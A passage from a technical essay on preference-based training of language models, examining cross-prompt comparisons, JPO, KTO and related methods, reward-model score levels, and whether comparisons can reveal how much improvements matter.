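When v = 0, the probability is again 1/6. It rises to 27% when v = 1, where prompts differ from each other as much as responses to one prompt do, and to 36% when v = 4. As v grows, the probability approaches one half, because the outcome then depends mostly on the prompt rather than on the earlier win or loss.

Comparison with the experiment requires excluding ties. Annotators chose a side in about 71% of mixed pairs (coincidentally the same percentage as before). The earlier loser won 19% of all mixed pairs, which is 27% of those where annotators chose a side and matches the prediction for v = 1. The match shows that a modest difference between prompts would be enough to explain the result, but it is not evidence that v is 1, since nobody measured how much the prompts differed.

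Random error would also be enough. Suppose the prompts have the same average quality, but every choice includes enough error that two annotators agree only 70% of the time, about the rate for the within-prompt comparisons. Error then makes some responses lose on their own prompt and some earlier losers win the later comparison. The same normal model now predicts that the loser will beat the winner 31% of the time. The prediction for this experiment should be somewhat lower, because recording disagreements as ties removes many of the close calls. But fixed scores, ordinary error and some difference between prompts can together easily produce 27%.

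The experiment shows that a response's wins and losses against other responses to the same prompt are a poor guide to how it ranks against responses to different prompts. Anyone who treats chosen responses as good examples and rejected ones as bad examples will mislabel some of both.

### Do the annotators' reasons show a changing standard?

Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators to explain their choices. They note that in the dog and chili example, the explanation for the cross-prompt choice was about accuracy, which the earlier explanations had not emphasised. They see this as a sign that the cross-prompt format brings out new kinds of reasoning.

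However, people usually explain a choice by naming a difference between the two options, so the reason they give depends on which options they are comparing. In another example, one Reddit post was by an atheist who wondered whether to ask out a devout Christian, and another was by someone whose partner never gave them presents. The annotator preferred the more direct and readable of two summaries of the second post. The losing summary then beat the winning summary of the atheist's post because it gave a fuller picture of the writer's feelings.

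The annotator could have reached both verdicts with fixed scores and equal weights for ease of reading and fullness, even though ease seems to have mattered more in one comparison and fullness in the next. Suppose the atheist summary scores 3 for ease and 1 for fullness, the losing summary about presents scores 1 and 4, and the winning one scores 4 and 2. The totals are then 4, 5 and 6. The winning summary about presents beats the losing one on ease, and the losing one beats the atheist summary on fullness.

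A third example gives their view more support. A user asked how to use garlic in cooking, and the response that won the within-prompt comparison listed some dishes and recommended buying garlic fresh. An annotator described it as relevant. The same response then lost to an answer about burning paper in a fireplace, and an annotator explained that the garlic response had not answered the query and had only provided a few facts. Two different workers may have written these comments. If one worker wrote both, that worker's opinion of the same response fell when it was compared with a better one.

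The published version cites research from psychology and economics, including a 1993 paper by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson, on how people value an option differently depending on what they compare it with. Judgements of chatbot responses probably depend on the comparison too, but the percentages in this experiment would look much the same with or without such an effect.

### A test that fixed scores would fail

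A cycle would be better evidence. Suppose a and b are responses to the same prompt, c is a response to another, and an annotator prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If each response had one fixed score, a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a, which is impossible.

The dog and chili examples show how this could happen. An annotator might judge the two answers about the dog by thoroughness and prefer A to B. Thoroughness is harder to compare between an answer about a dog's skin and a recipe, so the annotator might judge those pairs by friendliness instead. They would then prefer B, which opens with "Oh no!", to the chili response C, and C to the drier A. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle because the annotator used a different standard when the prompts differed.

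The experiment could not detect this. The cross-prompt set contains only one response to each prompt, so B was compared with a response about chili, while A was compared only with B, which it beat. Scores could fit any verdicts the annotators gave if B were placed above or below D, and A and C were then placed on the correct side of the responses they were compared with. A drawn response could appear in more than one cross-prompt comparison, so the data may contain some loops, but random matching among thousands of responses would create hardly any triangles. The test would require comparing both responses to a prompt with the same response to another prompt.

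#### Cycles from careless choices

Even with the right comparisons, some cycles would come from error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, ten people repeated their within-prompt choices after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only strong ones to test models.

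If people have a fixed ranking and depart from it at random with probability e, they repeat a choice with probability e² + (1 − e)². A repeat rate of 68% implies an e of 0.2. Now take three responses with the true order x, y, z. A cycle appears if the annotator gets only the comparison of x with z wrong, or gets both of the others wrong and that one right:

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16

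So about 16% of triples would form cycles even if nobody's standard had changed. Choosing at random would give 25%. The 16% is probably too high, since people make fewer mistakes when responses are far apart, but researchers could still easily mistake noise for a real change in standards. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the rate to about 9%.

Cycles also occur when the prompt stays the same. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of preferences between long answers, tested AI judges on triples of answers to the same question. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A study of cross-prompt judgement would therefore need to compare mixed-prompt triples with single-prompt triples that have similar gaps in quality. The results would point to the change of prompt as the cause only if the mixed-prompt triples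 produced more cycles.

#### Cycles from pooling people

A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle even when each member has a consistent ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three people and three responses to one prompt. In a simple version, one person ranks them x, y, z, another y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Two of the three people then prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

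The cleanest solution is to have the same person make all three choices. A stricter test can also work with pooled data if similar groups answer each question. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x". So if everyone has a fixed ranking, the shares of people who agree with each statement add up to at most 2. Random slips move each share towards one half and cannot raise the total above 2. In the example above, the total is exactly 2 (three times two thirds). If each share were 80%, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of people with fixed rankings could produce.

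*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applied statistical versions of both tests to Llama models. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, checks whether the majority choices form a consistent order. The second, a mixture model, checks whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. The three people above fail the first test and pass the second. The mixture model is the right test for cross-prompt comparisons from many annotators, because it does not count disagreement between people as a change of mind.

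#### Reading a cycle that remains

A cycle that survives these checks could still have more than one explanation. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using cycles to measure how unreliable an annotator is, assuming that the annotator uses the same criteria throughout. On that view, a developer should give less weight to annotators who produce many cycles. But if people's criteria change with the prompt, this rule would penalise them for judging in context.

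Asking annotators to repeat the same comparisons can help separate the two explanations. Cycles caused by carelessness should mostly disappear or change, while cycles caused by a stable habit of comparing by friendliness across prompts should come back. If within-prompt data merely lack information, adding cross-prompt comparisons can supply it, and a reward model that gives each response one score is still adequate. If the annotators' standard changes when the prompts differ, no set of scores can reproduce all of their choices, and the developer has to decide which comparisons to trust.

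### Some prompts are hard to compare

Sun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect cross-prompt choices to be more reliable than same-prompt ones. One model's responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, whereas responses to different prompts also differ because one prompt was easier. They prove that, if scores are normally distributed, the average gap in scores is at least as large across prompts as within them. If annotators make fewer mistakes when gaps are large, they should order cross-prompt pairs more accurately.

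In the experiment described above, workers' agreement fell to about 65% when they compared responses across prompts. Under the normal model with v = 1, an agreement rate of 70% within prompts should have risen to about 77%. The proof assumes that a gap of a given size is equally easy to see in both kinds of comparison, which seems doubtful for people. They have to read twice as many prompts and work out what a good answer to each would be before they can compare the responses. Sun and colleagues' own cross-prompt experiment avoided this problem because its annotators were reward models, which score each response separately.

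When two responses answer different prompts, an annotator's verdict can partly reflect the prompts. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing a response to "how to cook fried rice?" with a response to a user who wants to steal a neighbour's wifi. They expect annotators to favour the helpful response over the harmful one, or the reverse, whatever the quality of the answers. A good reply to the second user is probably a refusal, and it is unclear how an annotator should weigh an excellent refusal against a mediocre recipe. An annotator who dislikes the request may mark down a response that handled it perfectly.

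One proposal is to compare responses only when their prompts are sufficiently similar, which would make the choices easier. But if annotators compare recipes only with recipes and requests for wrongdoing only with other requests for wrongdoing, the data never connect the two groups, and the offset between them remains unknown. A chain of intermediate prompts could connect them, with some loss of precision at each link.

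The experiment used Reddit summaries and questions from a helpfulness dataset, so few of its comparisons involved morally different requests. Its results are about which response does its job better, and are much less informative about whether people can compare how acceptable the responses to such requests are.

There appears to be no published replication with human annotators as of late 2026. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected human valuations meant to be comparable across prompts, but their five annotators each judged the improvement from one response to another on the same prompt. The evidence on how people choose between responses to different prompts therefore still comes mainly from one set of crowdworkers, most of them in the United States and Canada, who judged the output of models now several years old.

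## Does training on comparisons across prompts make better models?

Cross-prompt comparisons can reveal the offset between two prompts, but knowing the offset doesn't change what the best possible chatbot would be. Cross-prompt data could still help in practice, because real training uses limited, noisy data and never reaches that optimum. Several experiments have found improvements, all using cross-prompt verdicts that either an AI system supplied or the researchers inferred from other labels.

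### A training objective for mixed pairs

DPO can't learn from a choice between the answer about the scratching dog and the answer about chili, because its formula relies on a term that cancels only when the prompts are the same. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed joint preference optimisation (JPO), which uses the probability of the prompt and response together. Let x₁ and y₁ be the prompt and response that the annotator chose, and x₂ and y₂ the ones they rejected. Training minimises

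loss = −log σ( β log [π(x₁, y₁) / π₀(x₁, y₁)] − β log [π(x₂, y₂) / π₀(x₂, y₂)] )

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. Each inner logarithm measures how much more probable a text, including its prompt, has become since training began. The loss falls as the chosen text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and β sets how much a given change affects the loss.

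The probability of the whole text is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given the prompt, so each logarithm splits in two:

β log [π(x, y) / π₀(x, y)] = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

JPO's score is the sum of DPO's score for the response and a term that depends only on the prompt. When both responses answer the same prompt, subtracting one score from the other cancels the prompt terms and leaves DPO. JPO can therefore train on within-prompt and cross-prompt choices together.

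When the prompts differ, training can also reduce the loss through the second part. Suppose β is 0.1, and the model has become twice as likely to give the winning answer about the dog and half as likely to give the losing answer about chili. The winner then leads by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. If the model also becomes twice as likely to write the question about the dog, the lead grows to 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21.

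This may seem pointless, since users write the questions. Bansal and colleagues describe the prompt term only as a correction factor, but a short derivation gives it a clearer role. Imagine a model that chooses prompts as well as responses, and maximises its score minus the usual penalty for drifting. It would favour prompts on which it can score well, and at the optimum

β log [π(x) / π₀(x)] = β log Z(x) − constant

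where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1, and the constant is the same for every prompt. The quantity β log Z(x) is exactly the part of the score that DPO leaves out. In the ideal case, then, JPO records the level of each prompt in the probability of the prompt, which a chatbot never uses, and its responses are the same as those of an ideal DPO model. If JPO produces better responses, the reason must be that it learns more from the available data.

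### Results on Mistral-7B

Bansal and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on example responses, then applied either DPO with ChatGPT's within-prompt choices or JPO with those choices plus ChatGPT's cross-prompt choices. Excluding ties, DPO used about 7,200 comparisons of Reddit summaries and JPO used about 14,900. For the helpfulness questions, the numbers were 9,400 and 17,900. ChatGPT then compared each model's responses to 500 new prompts against the datasets' reference responses.

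| Training method | Wins on Reddit summaries | Wins on helpfulness questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO (explained below) | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO's win rate was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on helpfulness questions, but JPO trained on about twice as many comparisons. Further tests on the summaries suggest that the extra data was not the main reason for its lead. When JPO trained on the same number of comparisons as DPO, half same-prompt and half cross-prompt, it won 71.9% of the time, 4.2 points more than DPO. With cross-prompt comparisons alone, it won 71.7% of the time. Increasing the number of cross-prompt comparisons from 4,000 to 9,000 changed the win rate by less than a point.

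Most of JPO's advantage on summaries could come from a different training formula rather than from the new comparisons. KTO doesn't need cross-prompt verdicts and apparently learned from the same within-prompt choices as DPO, yet it came within half a point of JPO's equal-size result on summaries. On the helpfulness questions, KTO did no better than DPO, so JPO's lead there is better evidence that the comparisons helped, but the researchers ran no equal-size test on those questions. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a margin of error of about four points, although testing every method on the same prompts makes the differences between methods somewhat more reliable.

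ChatGPT made the choices used for training and also judged the results. Human choices were not used in training. The experiment therefore shows that cross-prompt comparisons can help a model learn to write responses that ChatGPT would choose. ChatGPT agreed with the human annotators on 71% of cross-prompt comparisons for helpfulness questions, but only 60% for summaries, where JPO improved most over DPO.

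JPO also beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval2, a public test of 805 general instructions. For this test, Bansal and colleagues paired responses that had won on one prompt with responses that had lost on another and assumed that the winner was better, without collecting any cross-prompt judgements. Even with perfect annotators, about one in six such pairs would have the wrong label, as calculated in the previous section. These pairs contain no information about how anyone compares responses across prompts, so the gain must have another source. Part of it could come from tuning, since the researchers tried three learning rates for JPO but used a published recipe for DPO.

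### Earlier methods that contrast responses across prompts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, had already tried a more selective version of this pairing. Their method compares each chosen response with every rejected response in the same training batch, including those to other prompts. Their example pairs a request to explain photosynthesis with a request to describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth. A bad answer to the second would probably also be a bad answer to the first, so the model can learn from comparing it with a good answer to the first.

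The prompt term Z(x) no longer cancels in these contrasts. Yin and colleagues assume it is about the same for similar prompts, and use a sentence-similarity model to give less weight to contrasts between unrelated prompts. In a batch of eight prompts where seven are wholly unrelated to the first, their preferred setting gives about 51% of the weight to the first prompt's own pair and about 7% to each unrelated contrast.

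They trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the dataset's chosen ones. The model trained with DPO won 72.3% of the time. Giving every contrast equal weight reduced this to 68.4%, giving the true pair 80% of the weight brought it to 69.9%, and weighting by similarity raised it to 78.5%. Similarity weighting did better than the 80% weighting even though it probably gave the true pair less weight, so it seems to matter which prompts a developer contrasts. On Reddit summaries, though, similarity weighting beat DPO by only about one point. All the cross-prompt labels also came from the assumption that a winner on one prompt beats a loser on another.

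KTO goes further and needs no pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a model on single responses marked good or bad. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO measures each response by r, the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and compares it with a reference point z₀:

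good response: value = σ(β(r − z₀))

bad response: value = σ(β(z₀ − r))

Training raises these values. In theory, z₀ is the average amount by which the model's responses have drifted from the starting model. The method estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, and uses that estimate for the whole batch. Responses to different prompts therefore share one reference point, although the method never compares them directly.

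Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test they kept only one response per prompt, which removed all the pairs and 72% of the data. KTO still beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, though the margin of error on each figure was nearly four points. The ranking varies across studies. In Yin and colleagues' tests, KTO beat DPO on two Llama models but lost to it by 11 points on Mistral-7B.

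Most of the KTO experiments used preference data, with chosen responses marked good and rejected ones marked bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. It would mark a response recommending a dangerous dose of paracetamol as good if people chose it over one recommending a more dangerous dose. Having people label each response separately would avoid this, but Bansal and colleagues point out that KTO can't learn which of two good responses is better.

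### Are cross-prompt choices more accurate?

The normal model with v = 1 shows how much accuracy annotators could gain from the larger score gaps that Sun and colleagues expect when prompts differ. In that model, the difference between two responses to the same prompt has a variance of 2, so the average gap is

√2 × √(2/π) = 1.13

When the prompts differ, their averages add another 2 to the variance, and the average gap becomes

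√4 × √(2/π) = 1.60

Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would pick the higher-scoring response about 78% of the time instead of 73%.

These extra correct choices may be less useful than they seem. Half of the variance between prompts comes from the prompts themselves, so many choices will be correct only because one prompt was easier to answer well. Knowing which prompt is easier doesn't help a model choose between two responses to the same prompt. Very easy comparisons also provide little information about either response. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare them to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

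Sun and colleagues tested the idea with six language models (three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each) on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They had each model write ten responses to each of about 42,000 training prompts per dataset. They simulated an annotator's choices between responses using an existing "golden" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, and added errors more often when two scores were close. They trained small reward models on 40,000 of these choices. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to a test prompt and scored the pick with the golden model. Including other experiments on training formulas and annotator error, they did more than 12,000 training runs.

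Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons generally picked better responses. To find out why, Sun and colleagues varied how much the two responses to a prompt differed. They kept either the two middle-ranked responses out of ten or the best and the worst. Cross-prompt comparisons helped most with the middle-ranked responses, where ordinary comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. They helped less with the best and worst responses, but did no evident harm.

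Randomly drawn pairs had gaps about as small as those between the middle-ranked responses, so ordinary preference data may often have this problem. But a developer might also solve it by taking the two responses from different language models. The responses would then be more varied, and annotators could keep comparing answers to the same prompt.

The follow-up by Shen and colleagues studied how to choose which comparisons to label. Five hundred prompts with ten responses each yield 22,500 within-prompt pairs and about 12.5 million cross-prompt pairs. In most of their tests, reward models learned more from the same number of labels when pairs could cross prompts. The labels again came from golden reward models.

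### The annotator was a reward model

This choice of annotator is the main weakness of both studies. If the golden model was trained on within-prompt comparisons, an arbitrary offset could make it score the dog answer above the chili answer, and the researchers would record that ranking as correct. The golden model also evaluated the results, so a new reward model scored higher when it reproduced the golden model's quirks.

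The gains were largest for cross-prompt pairs in which both responses are middle-ranked for their own prompts. The problem is also worst for these pairs, because the winner depends mostly on the general level of the golden model's scores for each prompt. Training on them still helped the new reward models pick better responses *within* a prompt, so the levels can't have been random. The golden model probably rewards the same features of a text on many prompts. This suggests that one network is fairly consistent with itself, but people may not be, since human annotators agreed with each other less when prompts differed.

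*InfAlign* (2024) gives some reason for concern that the levels are arbitrary in practice. It examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, scoring 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The same score could correspond to a high rank on one prompt and a lower rank on another. However, some prompts do get better responses than others, and a reward model that captured this perfectly would show the same pattern.

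Human ratings offer a better test. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all the responses, and the researchers kept the 30% with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. The kept responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

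They then removed each reward model's level for each prompt by subtracting its average score on separately generated responses. This left the order of responses to each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their levels contained information about quality even though their training had not required it. The same was true of two recent AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, for which the average rating fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

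The levels were still far from accurate. Nearly all of the shortfall from the best possible selection came from keeping too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. Errors in ranking responses to the same prompt accounted for only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. The objection to Sun and colleagues' annotator therefore holds in a weaker form. A reward model's comparisons across prompts are noisy, but they are partly informative rather than arbitrary.

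Training on feedback with a common scale is one possible remedy. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the satisfaction users expressed in real conversations. On a test drawn from real conversations, it was better than conventional reward models at scoring good responses above bad ones when the prompts differed. But in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test against human ratings, its selections averaged 3.24, within the range of the six other models.

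### When scores carry over between prompts

Shen and colleagues discuss when cross-prompt labels make sense. If people's choices reflect a single scale that assigns each prompt-response pair a numerical score, any two responses can be compared. Learning from these choices also requires the scores to change smoothly as the prompt changes. For example, replacing a word without changing a question's meaning probably leaves the same responses helpful or harmful. But the scores might change so sharply between prompts that what a reward model learns from one doesn't help with another.

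Prompts that look similar may or may not have the same good answers. "How do I cook rice?" and "What's the best way to cook rice?" do. "How much paracetamol can I give a baby?" and "How much paracetamol can I give an adult?" look almost as similar, but a good answer to the second could be dangerous as an answer to the first. A method that weights prompts by similarity, such as Yin and colleagues', might treat both pairs as closely related.

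### Which decisions improve

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether human information about rating levels improves a reward model. They trained small models to match both the differences between ratings on a prompt and the prompt's average rating. They trained other models with the averages shuffled between prompts or left out. With four rated responses to each of 5,239 prompts, the larger model trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the one trained without averages. But it was slightly worse at ranking two responses to the same prompt (75.3% accuracy versus 76.1%).

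In a second experiment, on preference pairs, correct averages improved selection across prompts by 0.08 points over shuffled ones. When the models picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the improvement was only 0.02 points, and the true effect could be zero. The mathematics of the offset predicts this pattern, which makes Sun and colleagues' large gains in best-of-500 more surprising. Those gains may depend on having pairs of very similar responses, or on an annotator that applies the same standard everywhere.

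The ratings in these experiments came from people who scored responses one at a time. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model or reward model trained on people's own choices between responses to different prompts.

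## Can comparisons show how much one improvement matters against another?

Comparisons leave open both the prompt offset, which sets where zero lies on each prompt, and the unit, which sets how much a one-point improvement on one prompt matters compared with a one-point improvement on another. In the earlier example, the less dangerous of two paracetamol doses and the funnier of two limericks each led by 1. If the improvement in the dose matters five times as much as the improvement in the limerick, its lead should be 5.

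Unlike the offset, the unit changes the best possible model. With a lead of 1, the trained model in that example recommended the worse dose 27% of the time. A lead of 5 would cut this to 0.7%. Drifting from the starting model costs the same on every prompt, so the size of the lead determines how much drift is worthwhile. (Best-of-N is unaffected, as it is by the offset.)

Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this. Suppose a developer ranks models by their total expected score over all prompts. Two sets of scores, r₁ and r₂, give the same ranking of all possible models exactly when

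r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a. The offset b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but a has to be the same for all of them.

### Preferences over whole models

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences over whole models. On this view, preferring one response to another means preferring a model that gives the first response to an otherwise identical model that gives the second. Each comparison in preference data covers a difference on one prompt, but the developer has to choose between models that differ on many prompts at once.

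A model has limited capacity and has to stay close to its starting point during training, so improving its response to one prompt may make its response to another worse. The developer then needs to know which improvement matters more. If training could improve each response independently, this question would not arise, because the best model would give the best response to every prompt.

Their theorem is that no algorithm can always find the most preferred available model using only ordinal choices between responses to the same prompt, which record which response is better but not by how much. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with model 1 better on the first prompt and model 2 better on the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. The first developer therefore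 prefers model 1, and the second prefers model 2. Their annotators would record identical choices, so any algorithm would give both developers the same model, and one of them would get the model they like less. More data would not help, because the two datasets would still be identical.

In one illustration, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B has better style on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two comparisons to one, but model A is better overall by 99.6.

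The theorem does not show how often counting wins picks the wrong model, and counting may usually pick the right one. The theorem also applies only to algorithms that have no information beyond the comparisons. A developer who already knows that medical answers matter more can add that information by giving those answers extra weight in training or collecting more of them.

As evidence that training makes such trades, Whitfill and Slocum cite 100 validation comparisons they tracked during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. They conclude that DPO trades some prompts against others arbitrarily. Some of the 27 may be genuine trade-offs, but inconsistent labels could produce the same figure. Before DPO starts, the model in training is identical to the starting model, so every DPO score is zero and the loss on every comparison is log 2.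 The loss can rise above log 2 only if the rejected response has gained probability relative to the chosen one. The 27% is therefore the share of held-out comparisons that the model got wrong, and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors disagreed with each other about as often.

### Do choice frequencies reveal strength?

Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model can argue that the size of an improvement can be inferred from how often it wins. A large improvement should win nearly every time, and a small one only slightly more than half the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept this for a single person whose choices follow the model. With enough repeated comparisons of each pair, a developer could recover that person's scores up to a constant.

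How often each response wins can reflect strength of preference even across a group of annotators, but only if they make enough mistakes. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer response A, with a score gap of 0.5, and 40% strongly prefer response B, with a gap of 5. The first group often picks B by mistake, so A wins only 38% of comparisons and B, which has the higher average score, comes out ahead. Now suppose everyone judges more carefully, so that each gap is four times as large relative to the errors. A then wins 53% of comparisons, even though B still has the higher average score.

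Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads another by 10 in score loses to it about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that leads by 20 loses about once in 485 million. No realistic amount of data would be enough to distinguish the two leads.

Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency may track the wrong thing altogether. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every time, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat them as equally important. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write down a version of the model that makes the problem precise. They let the amount of random error, q(x), vary with the prompt:

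P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / q(x) )

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. A spelling fix worth 0.2, on a prompt where q is 0.05, wins 98% of the time. So does a medical fix worth 100 on a prompt where q is 25. Multiplying the gap and the error by the same number changes nothing that an annotator does, so choices reveal only the ratio between them. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gets its unit by assuming that q is the same everywhere.

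The form of the annotators' errors matters too. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers annotators who choose each response with a probability proportional to its value, rather than to e raised to its value. The better response then has a 67% chance of being chosen whether the values are 2 and 1 or 200 and 100. A developer would have to know in advance which rule people follow to interpret these choice rates.

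Because most pairs are compared only once, a reward model has to pool similar cases, such as corrections of medical errors, to estimate how often people prefer one response to the other. Pooling improves the estimate, but that frequency still doesn't show how much the improvement matters.

### How large can the loss be?

Zhao and colleagues treat training as learning which strategy to use on which prompts, where a strategy might be answering directly or checking each step. A model can't perfectly tell which prompts need which strategy, so it often has to use one strategy for many prompts. In a simplified version of their example, a direct strategy is worth 1 on each of two prompts and 0 on a third, where it fails. A careful strategy is worth 0.9 on each of the first two and 0.8 on the third. The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful one is worth more in total,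 2.6 against 2.

For any starting model and any training algorithm, there is provably some objective for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons lead to a poor result. For that objective, the best available model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case over all possible objectives, so it doesn't predict how far an ordinary chatbot falls short of the best available model.

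Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider its reasoning, is a real example of a careful strategy that comparisons discourage. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct. It does harm only if training on it also discourages backtracking on problems that need it, which the experiment did not test.

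If annotators add a few numerical judgements, for instance by flagging especially bad responses or saying how strong some of their preferences are, a known voting method keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number of judgements needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Developers could therefore keep collecting comparisons and supplement them with these judgements.

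Gölz and colleagues study the same kind of loss when the differences are between people rather than prompts. They define an alignment method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1, everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, and each person makes one comparison. If people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, their theorem gives a distortion of at least 2.5. So for some populations, no method can deliver more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited data.

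They also found that RLHF can do far worse than this minimum, with a loss that grows exponentially as people's choices depend more sharply on utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses the starting model tends to write. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible method. This is a good defence of RLHF against other methods that use the same choices, but the minimum loss applies to all of them.

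### Better answers and higher stakes

Cross-prompt comparisons connect one prompt's scores to another's, but they don't supply the unit, because annotators judge which response does better by its own prompt, not which improvement matters more. Suppose annotators rank four responses from best to worst: a brilliant limerick, a correct paracetamol dose, a slightly wrong dose and a dreadful limerick. The two limericks are further apart in quality than the two doses. A developer who used those gaps as weights would put more effort into limericks, although the small error in the dose could hurt a child.

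Ratings of quality have the same problem. In the large dataset *UltraFeedback*, a language model scored responses to each prompt. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) lists the pairs of responses with the widest gaps in score. The prompt for one pair was a request to forget all earlier prompts and respond with "OK". The response "OK" scored 10, and a polite offer of help scored 2. The offer clearly failed to do what the prompt asked, but the failure mattered very little.

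Annotators would have to compare one improvement directly with another. For example, a developer could ask whether they would rather correct the dose or improve the limerick. This is still a simple choice, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result showing that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences by size is enough to determine people's utilities up to a linear transformation, and this determines the common unit too.

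### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum ask for a number instead. Annotators see a prompt and two responses, choose the better one, and state the most they would pay to get it in place of the other. Economists call this willingness to pay, and often use it to value things that have no market price, such as clean air. Five dollars buys five times as much as one dollar, whereas a rating of 5 on a five-point scale isn't five times as good as a rating of 1. (This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator however many they have already spent.)

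The reward model learns scores whose gaps match the payments. If w is the payment for moving from response y to response y′, training minimises the sum of

[r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]²

A version for DPO, called CDPO (C for "cardinal", meaning that the data record amounts), replaces r with DPO's score. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising these scores always selects the preferred model if the payments are accurate and there are enough of them.

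Five hired annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave over 25,000 judgements on prompts from Anthropic's preference data and Arena. They reported that stating an amount made each judgement take about 6–10% longer. In a separate small test, they agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier experiments that found little difference between hypothetical and real payments. If people exaggerated every amount by the same factor, all the models' scores would be multiplied by that factor and their ranking would stay the same. Exaggerating more for some subjects, such as safety, could change the ranking. Annotators may also find it hard to say what correct advice about a drug is worth if they will never take it.

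Combining the annotators' answers creates another problem. Some annotators stated amounts of money, while others valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. To put everyone on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's values by their standard deviation. They justify this by the theorem that a common multiplier is harmless, but here the multiplier differs between annotators, and each annotator judged different items. If one annotator got most of the medical questions, this step would shrink the value of medical improvements, though random assignment would largely prevent this.

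The values in two published examples are sensible, but they could reflect the difference in quality between the responses rather than how much anyone needed the answer. One randomly chosen case with a high value, 6.34, was a question about common data structures in programming. The better response listed several, and the worse one was a spreadsheet error message. A case with a low value, 0.13, compared two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

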